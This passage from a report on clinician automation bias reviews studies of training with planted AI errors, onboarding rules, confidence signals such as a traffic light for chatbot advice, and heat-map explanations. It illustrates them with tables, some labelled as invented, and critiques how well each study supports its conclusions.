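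*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes more pessimistically that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey also worked on the Berlin experiments, and the two positions are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since failure practice reduced the error but some people still made it.

Training had a better chance of working in these experiments than it would in a hospital. Students found out quickly when a repair was wrong because the alarm stayed on, whereas a radiologist may wait months to learn that she missed a cancer. The students could also settle any doubt by looking up a few readings. The researchers did not measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so under-reliance could have risen unnoticed.

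### Choosing which failures to teach

A clinician who practices on a few random AI errors may become more careful without learning which cases need care. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a way to choose practice cases that teach this. They assume that a person facing a new case recalls similar cases from training and does what worked there. If she recalls none, she follows her old habit. A good practice case therefore represents many similar cases in which her habit leads to mistakes.

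Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated more of this process. Their method, IntegrAI, needs a set of cases with known answers, the AI's answer to each, people's answers without the AI, and a record of when people relied on it. A program places similar cases near each other and searches for neighbourhoods in which people should change their habit. For each neighbourhood, it calculates

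gain = errors under the present habit − errors if people followed a new rule

The rule is either "use the AI's answer" or "use your own". The program gives priority to groups with a large gain and can require that the same rule be best for most cases in the group. It also limits group size, because very small groups are hardly worth teaching and very large ones are too vague to describe.

A language model then writes a description of the group, using examples from inside and outside it. The program looks for cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model revises the description to account for them. For one group of road images, the first description was of highways at night, and the later version added that the roads were nearly empty.

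### An invented example from mammography

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 old mammograms with known outcomes. Its radiologists have read each one with and without the software, deciding only whether to recall the woman. The program finds three groups. The error columns count only cases where following the rule would change the radiologists' decision.

| Invented group | Present habit | Errors under the habit | Rule | Errors under the rule | Gain |
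|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier breast surgery | Accept the software's answer in 120 cases | 42 | Use your own reading | 18 | 24 |
| Tiny calcium deposits | Ignore the software's answer in 100 cases | 30 | Use the software's answer | 10 | 20 |
| A rare type of implant | Accept the software's answer in 5 cases | 3 | Use your own reading | 0 | 3 |

The hospital would teach the first two rules. It would drop the implant group, which contains only six women, if it required each group to make up at least 1% of all cases, as Mozannar and colleagues did in their tests.

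In the lesson on surgery, a radiologist sees one mammogram from the group and the software's suggestion to recall the woman. She makes her decision and then learns that the woman was healthy and the software had mistaken a scar for a tumour. Next, she reads the rule, sees how often radiologists and the software are right in this group, and looks at more images from it. After the last lesson, she repeats any lessons she got wrong.

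The rule on surgery does not help a radiologist tell right advice from wrong in the cases it covers. Of the 120 suggestions that radiologists used to accept, 78 were right and 42 were wrong, and she would now ignore them all. The rule is still worth following because radiologists make only 18 errors on these cases when they work alone. It works only for readers who are good at the task without help, and a first-year resident might do better following the software even on these cases.

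Under the rule on calcium deposits, the clinician should rely on the software more. A good set of practice cases therefore includes some in which the AI is right but the clinician tends to overrule it, as well as some in which the AI is wrong.

### What people learned from chosen examples

Mozannar and colleagues tested the 2021 version on 150 online crowd workers. The workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI, which was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 practised on nine chosen examples. After each, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples, then wrote down a rule in their own words. Another 50 had no practice but, unlike the first group, could see the AI's answer during the test. The last 50 practised on examples selected by an older method.

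| Average score, where 100 means a perfect match with the correct answers | Taught with chosen examples | No practice |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions they answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions they handed to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

The taught workers did better than the untaught workers on the questions they answered themselves, but they more often handed over questions that the AI got wrong. The lesson therefore did not reduce over-reliance by the measure that matters here. The comparison is unfair to the lesson, though, because only the untaught workers could read the AI's answer before accepting it. In this test, nine examples roughly made up for not seeing the answer, which is useful but far from what a hospital wants to know.

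Half of the taught workers wrote down the correct lesson, such as that the AI was bad at questions about a particular topic, compared with only 14 of the 50 workers who saw the older method's examples. Among the taught workers, those who wrote down the correct lesson scored 62.8, and the rest scored 53.5. The higher scorers may have been more attentive, so the lesson may not explain the whole difference. Still, if half the learners miss the lesson when an AI fails on entire topics, more will probably miss it when a real product fails on an untidy mix of cases.

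Because the success rate was low, Mozannar's team gave people the rule in words in the 2023 version. Crowd workers then looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, with about 50 people in each condition, or answered multiple-choice exam questions.

| Correct answers | Road images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
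| People with AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, rules shown on screen but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points on the road images, where people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The lessons had no effect on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI was so much more accurate than the people that the rules didn't matter, and that its explanations often showed when it was unsure.

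Even in the study where the lessons worked, people may have improved mostly by accepting correct advice they used to ignore, rather than by rejecting wrong advice. After the lessons, they pressed the button to use the AI's answer in 25.5% of road images, up from 16.5%.

The researchers also gave some people practice and feedback on groups that another program had found, but not the written rules. These people scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the 5.4-point gain came from more than familiarity with the task. But scores after the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. Practice with feedback may have produced much of the gain, and a hospital could provide that without a program that finds groups.

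### Language models fail less neatly

A radiologist can remember that a tool struggles with scars. It is less clear what a physician should remember about a chatbot, which handles thousands of topics and may fail on an easy question after answering a hard one. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had not worked for language models. They describe a group of questions by two numbers:

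coverage = the model's errors in the group / all of the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A group is worth teaching if its coverage and error ratio are both high. For example, if a chatbot makes 100 errors in all, and 30 of them are on a group of 80 questions about drug doses, the group's coverage is 30% and its error ratio is 0.6 (30 wrong answers to 50 right ones). Stringham and colleagues set the minimum ratio at 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, but note that a lower minimum may suit medicine.

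They found such groups in a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each problem requires. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A person who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Both models are old, and if errors keep getting rarer and more scattered as models improve, there will be less for a short lesson to teach.

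Even where patterns in the errors exist, automatic methods often don't find them reliably. Stringham and colleagues tested whether such methods could identify groups already known to be error-prone. One method that only prompted a language model to describe the errors came close, but IntegrAI did not. Vague or mistaken rules could explain why the exam lessons failed.

Stringham and colleagues also tested people after giving them correct descriptions of the patterns. The participants became better at predicting when the model would fail, but their accuracy with the model's help did not improve. The researchers point out that someone may rightly ignore the AI and then be unable to solve the problem herself. Predicting failure is still useful in a hospital if the clinician can ask a colleague or order a test.

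A chatbot's errors also depend on what the clinician tells it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) finds that some models readily adopt a physician's reasoning while others keep to their own, and recommends different training for each kind. A physician who types a mistaken diagnosis into the first kind may get it back with supporting arguments. A fixed set of wrong answers cannot prepare her for this, because her own input helps cause the error. She would need to practise in live conversation with the model she will use, and deliberately give it a wrong idea.

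### Planted errors in clinical training

Medical researchers have often planted AI errors, as in the Lahore trial, to test clinicians rather than train them. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a more realistic test, in which clinicians reviewed patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a physical simulation facility. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe, such as a large increase in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure was already high. The researchers measured whether clinicians rejected the advice or asked a senior colleague for help, and whether another person could sway them.

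Hospitals could turn this set-up into training by adding a discussion after each case and a second test with new cases. The training would let clinicians practise skills that a quiz leaves out, including asking for help and resisting pressure from someone else in the room.

Hodder (2025), a medical student writing for the American College of Radiology, proposes that radiology departments instead collect the AI's real errors in a library and use them in teaching. In one of her examples, residents review scans that the hospital's software has flagged for bleeding around the brain and say whether they agree and why. In another, the software mislabels a surgical scar as pneumonia. Hodder expects these sessions to sharpen pattern recognition and build healthy scepticism, but she reports no results.

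The best part of her plan is that residents have to explain the disagreement, which makes them look for evidence in the image instead of guessing whether the software is wrong. But a session built only on flagged scans would leave out the bleeds that the software missed. If the Berlin results carry over to radiology, residents would learn to question the software's alarms but not to search for bleeds on scans it hasn't flagged.

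Practice can also train the wrong skill. In the Copenhagen trial, students practiced measuring decay on an X-ray but not rejecting a wrong AI prediction.

### Too many errors in practice

A practice set full of AI errors could leave clinicians too suspicious. The International Communication Association's *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016) describes an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol, who asked people to forecast schedules for hospital operating rooms. After receiving bad advice, people were less likely to return to an automated adviser than to a human one. The task was new to the participants, so they had little else to judge the adviser by. Experienced clinicians may be more forgiving.

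Suspicion of the AI can be the right response in training but the wrong one in the clinic. Suppose a clinician is right in 80% of cases on her own, each case has two possible answers, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. The AI is wrong in half of the practice cases but in only one in ten clinic cases. When she and the AI disagree, she is then right 80% of the time in training but only about 31% of the time in the clinic.

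| Of 100 cases | AI right, clinician wrong | AI wrong, clinician right |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 10 | 40 |
| Clinic | 18 | 8 |

A clinician who is right in four out of five disagreements with the AI on practice cases learns to trust her own judgment. In 100 cases in the clinic, she and the AI disagree on 26, and the AI is right in 18 of those. If she always keeps her own answer, she will be right in 80 of the 100 cases, compared with 90 if she accepts every suggestion.

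Showing only successes is the opposite mistake. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues opened with ten correct suggestions, which, according to Sánchez, served to make the system credible. A vendor's demonstration with hand-picked cases could have the same effect.

A hospital can tell clinicians that the practice set contains more errors than they will meet at work, and finish with a round at the normal error rate. It should also measure how much correct advice they reject. A single wrong diagnosis had a clear effect on the students in the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, so a course may need only a few errors of each kind. Teaching clinicians which cases are risky does less harm than teaching them to doubt the AI in general, because they can still accept its advice on the other cases.

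### New failures and software updates

Lessons about an AI's known failures may not help people spot others. In the 2021 experiment, the nine examples covered nine of the AI's eleven topics. When workers who had been taught handed over questions on the two missing topics, they scored about eight points lower than on the topics they had practised. There were few such questions, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that practice on some topics taught workers to spot failures on others.

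A software update can make a good rule harmful. In the invented mammography example, the software was wrong in 42 of the 120 post-surgery cases, and radiologists alone were wrong in 18. If an update cut the software's errors to 6, a radiologist who still followed the old rule and relied on her own reading would make 12 more errors than if she accepted the software's answer. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that people must revise their understanding of an AI whenever it changes. Hospitals that teach specific rules would therefore have to recheck them after every significant update and tell clinicians which ones no longer apply. A general warning goes out of date more slowly than a specific rule, but it gives clinicians less guidance.

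### Where the cases come from

Building these lessons requires data that many hospitals do not have. For the road images, Mozannar and colleagues already had the correct answers, and they first asked 25 people to do the task with and without the AI. A hospital would have to ask its radiologists for extra readings with and without the AI, and wait for biopsies or later scans to establish the correct answers.

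The teaching program may not need data on how much people already tend to rely on the AI. In 2021, Mozannar's team tested this on simulated learners. When the program had all its data, the learners ended up 6.4 percentage points below the best possible accuracy. Without the data on prior reliance, the gap was 6.9 points. The gap grew to 13.5 points when the program lacked data on which cases people got wrong by themselves, not far from the 16.7 points for learners who had no lessons.

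If real clinicians resemble these simulated learners, hospitals mainly need to know where clinicians and the software each go wrong. Running the tool in the background first, as NYU Langone does, would let hospitals learn this and build the lessons before anyone uses the tool.

Rare errors remain a problem because a single hospital sees so few of them. At the detection rate of the MASAI trial, a hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would find about 64 cancers. If its software missed one in ten, the hospital would collect about six missed cancers a year, too few to reveal a pattern. Several hospitals with the same product could pool their cases, or regulators could require the vendor to share errors from all its customers. Each hospital would still have to check that the patterns hold for its own machines and patients.

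Invented cases are a cheaper source of practice material. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used synthetic patient cases reviewed by experts, and its researchers expect language models to make large simulation studies affordable. Such cases can give clinicians practice in questioning advice, but they are written descriptions without images. They also cannot show where a particular product fails, because the case writer decides what the AI gets wrong.

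## Telling clinicians how reliable the system is

A hospital can also give clinicians a reliability signal, meaning information on how likely the AI is to be right. A short module can easily include a signal about the system as a whole, such as "right in 80% of cases", but the software has to provide any signal about an individual case. Signals about individual cases have worked better in experiments so far, but a misleading one can make people accept more bad advice than they would with no signal.

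### What clinicians ask for

In *Hello AI*, Cai and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them AI predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the system's strengths and limits, what its developers had designed it to do best, and how strict it was. Strictness matters because pathologists can disagree about borderline tumours. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade them as more serious can allow for that when asking for a second opinion, and could do the same with software if told how strictly it grades them.

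The design objective matters for a similar reason. If developers tuned the software to miss as few cancers as possible, it will raise more false alarms, and each alarm will be less likely to indicate cancer.

Members of the same team later wrote introductory materials for an AI assistant that helps grade prostate cancer. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, they report that writing them changed their understanding of what users needed. Vendors may therefore benefit from drafting such materials before they finish the product.

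Developers now often answer these questions in a fact sheet, a short document that describes what a model is for, what data it was trained on, how it performed in tests and where clinicians should not use it. An American hospital could simply use fact sheets to provide the information about each tool that the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend. A fact sheet costs little to produce, and a clinician can read it in a few minutes.

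The interviews recorded what pathologists wanted to know but did not test whether knowing it would improve their decisions. Five years later, in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) still saw a lack of understanding of how to introduce AI to users without a technical background. Their study also relied on interviews, with 12 health professionals and four students.

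### What physicians did with the information

Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, tested the effect on decisions. They asked 32 physicians to choose between two unnamed treatments, "red" and "blue", for 12 versions of the same patient, a 62-year-old man with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians received information in stages and chose again after each one:

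1. The results of a randomised trial, which always favoured red.
2. An AI model's prediction for this particular patient.
3. Whether the model had learned from similar patients, and how well it had performed on outside data.
4. For three versions only, the result of a replication test, in which the model tries to reproduce the trial's findings using records of comparable patients treated outside the trial.

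The researchers simulated both the trial and the model, so no physician could recognise either.

When the model predicted no survival benefit from the red treatment, most physicians switched to the blue treatment before reading anything about how the model had been built. In one version 66% switched, and in another, where the model also predicted worse side effects from the red treatment, 88% did.

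The patient in version K was too ill to have qualified for the trial, and he had kidney disease, which was absent from the model's training data. After seeing the model's prediction, 23 of the 32 physicians switched to blue. When they then learned that the model had not been trained on patients like him, their average confidence fell, but only three changed their choice. Because the disclosure affected how physicians felt about the decision more than what they decided, a questionnaire on trust would have made it look more effective than it was.

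The same disclosure had more influence in version L, where nine physicians changed their choice. In that version the model predicted worse side effects from blue, so the physicians already had a reason to hesitate. Information about a model's training may change a close decision but not one that a physician has settled on.

Some physicians found the disclosure reassuring. Six physicians discussed version K with the researchers afterwards, and one treated the gap in the training data as a disclaimer, since the model had performed well elsewhere. This physician said of the model, "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it." Six interviews are too few to show how common this reaction is, but a hospital that publishes a tool's limitations should not assume that clinicians will become more careful.

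Hussain and colleagues interpret the early switching as a sign of automation bias. This slightly overstates the results, because no version of the patient had a correct answer, so the experiment does not measure over-reliance. In the versions where 66% and 88% switched, the model had learned from similar patients, and a physician could reasonably prefer a prediction for her patient to a trial average. The screen also labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the prediction "Patient Level", which the researchers acknowledge may have made the model seem more relevant. In version K, neither the trial nor the model suited the patient. The experiment does show that physicians acted on a prediction before they had any grounds to judge its quality, and that a later warning seldom changed their minds.

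Showing the warning before the prediction might work better. Hussain and colleagues suggest designs that make clinicians review the model's quality first, but their experiment always showed the prediction first, so they did not test this order.

Twenty of the 32 physicians also could not correctly describe the replication test after reading about it, even though their confidence tended to rise when the model passed and fall when it failed. A clinician who doesn't know how the test works can still use a pass or fail, as she does with many laboratory results, but she cannot tell how much the result matters for her patient. For example, a model could reproduce a trial's average result and still be wrong about patients who were too ill to join the trial.

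Twenty-nine of the 32 physicians were still in specialist training, and on average they rated their comfort with machine learning at 2.2 out of 5. More experienced oncologists might have relied more on their own knowledge of the disease.

### Why overall accuracy helps so little

A fact sheet usually describes how a model performs on average, but clinicians cannot tell from an average which suggestions to reject. For example, suppose the software is right in 80 of 100 cases and the clinician alone would be right in 75. The clinician cannot tell from these figures which 20 of the software's suggestions are wrong.

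| Invented example | Cases | Software right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 70 | 67 | 53 |
| Unusual cases | 30 | 13 | 22 |
| All cases | 100 | 80 | 75 |

If she knows only the totals, the best she can do is accept every suggestion and be right 80 times. If the software marks the unusual cases as ones it handles badly, she can use its answers for the routine cases and her own for the rest, and be right 67 + 22 = 89 times. As with the rule on earlier breast surgery, this works only if she does better than the software on the unusual cases.

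An overall accuracy figure may not hold for the cases a clinician sees. In the experiments in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants read that the AI was 90% accurate, but 10 of their 30 cases came from groups in which it did significantly worse. Clinicians could face the same problem if their hospital's patients differ from those in the vendor's tests.

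### Overall accuracy, confidence and similar cases compared

In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (September 2026), Gurney, Behzad and colleagues recommended that AI decision support show physicians how the system has performed on similar past cases. They drew on an experiment with 272 people in which, they report, information about similar cases improved decisions but stating the system's overall accuracy did not.

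The original study, by Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Predictions*, recruited American adults, not physicians, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants guessed whether people in California earned more or less than $80,000 a year, based on details such as education, job and working hours. The researchers chose this task partly because, unlike medical diagnosis, it requires no expertise.

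One group worked without AI, and the other four saw an AI's suggestion for each case. Of those four, one saw only the suggestion, one also saw the AI's overall accuracy of 80%, one saw its confidence in that suggestion, and one saw both its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people. Everyone did ten practice cases and then 40 scored ones, and learned after each answer whether it was right. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 scored cases.

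The AI was a collection of decision trees, each a series of simple questions leading to an answer, and its confidence reflected how strongly the trees agreed. To work out its accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained another decision tree to predict where the AI went wrong. This tree sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the screen showed

accuracy for similar people = people in the group the AI got right / all people in the group

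In a hospital, the group might be 200 earlier mammograms from women who had had breast surgery. If the software was right on 130 of them, the radiologist would see an accuracy of 65%. This figure is unreliable when the group is small. If the software had been right on 13 of only 20 mammograms, the radiologist would still see 65%, but the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

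The researchers deliberately made the signals imperfect. For half of the AI's errors, confidence and accuracy for similar people were both below 80%, which gave a useful warning. For the other half, both were above 80%, which made the wrong suggestions look safe.

The scores in the table are from Behzad and colleagues. The acceptance rates are their statistical models' estimates for a 37-year-old who got eight of the ten practice cases right.

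| What people saw | Correct answers | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted, signal low | Wrong advice accepted, signal high | All wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – | – |
| Suggestion alone | 79.0% | 93% | 61% | 85% | 73% |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 95% | 69% | 88% | 78% |
| With confidence | 82.5% | 97% | 49% | 94% | 72% |
| With accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 97% | 47% | 91% | 69% |

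People who saw only the suggestion, or the suggestion and the overall accuracy, judged the same cases without seeing the low or high signals.

Knowing the system's overall accuracy made people accept more of its advice, both right and wrong, though only the increase for right advice was statistically significant. They did not score significantly better than people without AI, and they would have scored slightly higher if they had accepted every suggestion.

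The two groups with a signal for each case scored significantly better than people without AI, but neither accepted significantly less wrong advice overall than people who saw the suggestion alone. They rejected more of the errors that came with a low signal but accepted more of those with a high one, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Most of their improvement came from accepting more correct advice, so the signals mainly reduced under-reliance. A hospital might welcome that, but hospitals usually want a safeguard against wrong advice to reduce over-reliance.

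When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw that it had been highly accurate for similar people were more likely to follow its wrong suggestion than people who saw no signal. They followed it slightly less often than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference could be due to chance. These original results do not support Gurney and colleagues' claim that information about similar cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident." Confidence scores also helped at least as much overall as information about similar cases, so the experiment gives hospitals little reason to prefer one signal to the other.

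Gurney and colleagues also suggest that people learn when to rely on a system through exposure rather than explanation, because participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI better. But all the groups had the same number of cases and the same feedback, so the experiment did not compare exposure with explanation. The feedback may have helped people work out how much to trust the signals, and a radiologist who waits months for an outcome has less opportunity to do this.

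### A traffic light for chatbot advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, Qazi and colleagues in the Lahore group randomly assigned 72 physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six vignettes with or without warning signals. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. As in the group's earlier trial, physicians could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and all of them had already taken a course in using one.

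Physicians given the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could therefore be small or almost twice the estimate. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that anything helps trained physicians deal with wrong AI advice, because it comes from a randomised comparison of physicians working on medical cases.

The signals had two parts. One was a line at the top of the panel giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions. The other was a rating of the recommendation below it, shown as a number and a traffic light. According to the trial's registry entry, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each state how confident they are in the recommendation, and the software takes the average:

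rating = (confidence of Claude + confidence of Gemini + confidence of GPT) / 3

The light is red if the rating is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions, orange if it is at or above that accuracy but below 100%, and green only if all three models are 100% confident. For example, if ChatGPT's accuracy is 90%, a rating of 85% gives a red light and a rating of 95% gives an orange one.

| Invented confidence ratings | Average | Light |
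|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |
| 95%, 95%, 92% | 94% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 73% | 91% | Orange |
| 90%, 80%, 40% | 70% | Red |

In the third row, one model's confidence is low, but the average hides this. The threshold is also odd, because both orange lights would turn red if ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions were 95%, even with the same patients and recommendations. Comparing a model's stated confidence with its test score makes sense only if the stated confidence is a good estimate of how often the model is right.

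The trial cannot show which part of the signal helped, because one group saw both parts and the other saw neither. Separating their effects would take four groups: accuracy line only, traffic light only, both, and neither. The income experiment suggests that most of the benefit came from the traffic light, since knowing the overall accuracy helped so little there, but physicians reading a vignette may respond differently from lay people guessing incomes.

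The overall score also does not show that physicians accepted less wrong advice, because it combines the three vignettes with errors and the three without. If the signals made no difference when the advice was right, the whole benefit came from the vignettes with errors and was about 15 points for each wrong recommendation. Under the same kind of assumption, each wrong recommendation in the earlier planted-error trial lowered physicians' scores by about 28 points. The signals might therefore prevent around half the loss, although the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT. But some of the benefit may instead have come from physicians accepting good advice more readily, as the participants in the income experiment did. Qazi and colleagues plan to release the physicians' anonymous data when a journal publishes the article, which should make it possible to tell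 where the benefit came from.

### When the signal is wrong

Errors were easier for the traffic light to flag in the trial than they would be in a clinic. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three models were checking mistakes that ChatGPT might never have made. One of the three was GPT-5.1, which had also generated the recommendations. If GPT-5.1 makes a mistake of its own because it has learned something false about a disease, it may well give that mistake a high confidence rating. Claude and Gemini may have learned the same falsehood if they were trained on similar texts. The physician would then see an orange or green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

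A signal has to catch a minimum share of the AI's errors before it reduces over-reliance at all. In the income experiment, a low confidence score cut acceptance of wrong advice by about 12 percentage points, from 61% to 49%. A high score raised it by about 9 points, from 85% to 94%. If f is the share of the AI's errors that get a low score, the two effects balance when

12 × f = 9 × (1 − f)

f = 9 / 21, or about 43%

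A confidence score that flagged fewer than 43% of the errors would have led people to accept more wrong advice than having no score. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 30% for accuracy on similar people. The thresholds for clinicians will differ, but there will be one wherever a reassuring signal makes people less careful. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

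Many systems would need extra work to supply a trustworthy confidence score. A score is well calibrated if suggestions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence* (2024) notes that this is technically hard to achieve, and that deep learning, the method behind most software that reads medical images, is known for producing miscalibrated scores. If the software is right in only 70% of the cases where it shows 90%, a radiologist who believes the number will rely on the software too much.

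False warnings cause the opposite problem, and they become more common as the AI's errors become rarer. Suppose a traffic light turns red for 70% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones. If half of 100 suggestions are wrong, as in the trial, physicians see 40 red lights, and 35 mark real errors. If only ten are wrong, which is closer to the error rate of a useful product, they see 16 red lights, and only seven mark real errors. A clinician who rejected every suggestion with a red light would then reject nine right suggestions and seven wrong ones. The light is still useful if she treats it as a reason to check the case again, but after enough false warnings she may stop checking, as clinicians do with other alerts.

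A short module could teach clinicians how to respond to each colour, including that an orange light does not mean the advice is safe. For that, the hospital needs to know how accurate the light is for its own patients. It could run the signal on past cases with known outcomes and count how many of the AI's errors and how many of its correct suggestions get a red light. It would have to repeat the count after any update to the AI or to a model that rates it, because an update could change how reliable the advice is at each colour without any visible change on the screen.

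## Explanations and the order in which clinician and AI judge

A hospital can also change the software, or the routine around it, without teaching clinicians about AI. The software can explain each suggestion, for instance by marking the part of an X-ray that led to it. The hospital can also ask clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the suggestion. Experiments conflict on whether explanations reduce over-reliance, and the two that showed a clear reduction share a design weakness. Recording a judgement first gives clinicians something to compare the advice with, but radiologists sometimes drop a correct first reading when the AI disagrees.

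### What an explanation has to reveal

An explanation can expose wrong advice only if the explanation looks wrong. If the software suggests pneumonia and its heat map covers the patient's shoulder, a radiologist has a reason to reject the suggestion. But if the heat map covers a cloudy patch in the lung, the suggestion looks sound, even if the patch is fluid from heart failure.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports an experiment with written and visual explanations, and the results fit this reasoning. Explanations helped when they and the advice were both right or both wrong, and did harm when only one was right.

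| | Mostly correct explanation | Mostly incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Helps | Harms |
| Wrong advice | Harms, because people agree with the advice | Helps |

A vendor that improves its explanations without improving its advice could therefore increase over-reliance.

According to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the FDA calls on developers to make their software's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. This protects patients only if clinicians recognise bad logic.

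### Heat maps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether they do. The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

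One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith explain that its heat maps showed the model was using irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old age but not a sign of pneumonia.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their accuracy with it.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
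|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered only about a fifth of that. This improvement could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps may have been useless, or they may have reversed more than half of the drop.

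This was a favourable test for explanations, because the heat maps highlighted something irrelevant when the advice was biased. Jabbour, quoted by Malcom and Smith, says a clinician has to understand what the explanation means. Someone who doesn't know that a model can use bone density as a stand-in for age may see a bright patch over the spine and not recognise it as a sign of bias. In the experiment, 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. A short module could easily teach them that, but the experiment did not compare trained with untrained clinicians, so it cannot show whether training would have helped them read the heat maps.

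### Boxes that speed up agreement

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a study by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and other institutions that compared two kinds of explanation. They asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. Six of the suggestions were right. As an explanation, some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, while others saw a similar image from an earlier case.

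| | Box around the area | Similar earlier image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The researchers also measured "simple trust", or how quickly physicians came to agree or disagree with the advice. Boxes increased it whether the advice was right or wrong. But this measure combines how often physicians agree with how fast they do so. When the advice was wrong, accuracy differed by only 2.5 points between the two groups, which could be chance, so the increase in "trust" probably came mostly from physicians accepting wrong advice faster, rather than more often.

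Since everyone received some explanation, the experiment cannot show whether a box is better or worse than a suggestion alone. It does show that physicians judge poorly what influences them. The boxes changed their accuracy and speed, but physicians did not rate the advice as significantly more useful with a box than with a similar image. If a hospital chose between two displays by asking its radiologists which they preferred, it could easily pick the one that leads to more errors.

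### The experiment in which heat maps halved the error rate

Pesapane and colleagues obtained a much more encouraging result in 2026, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI suggestions, and finally with AI suggestions and heat maps. At least a month passed between sessions. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggested categories up or down by one.

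When radiologists saw an altered suggestion before making a decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases (65 of 180) without a heat map and 17.8% (32 of 180) with one. The rate fell most among less experienced readers, from 41.7% to 20.0%. If heat maps do halve over-reliance, they would reduce it more than any short module described so far.

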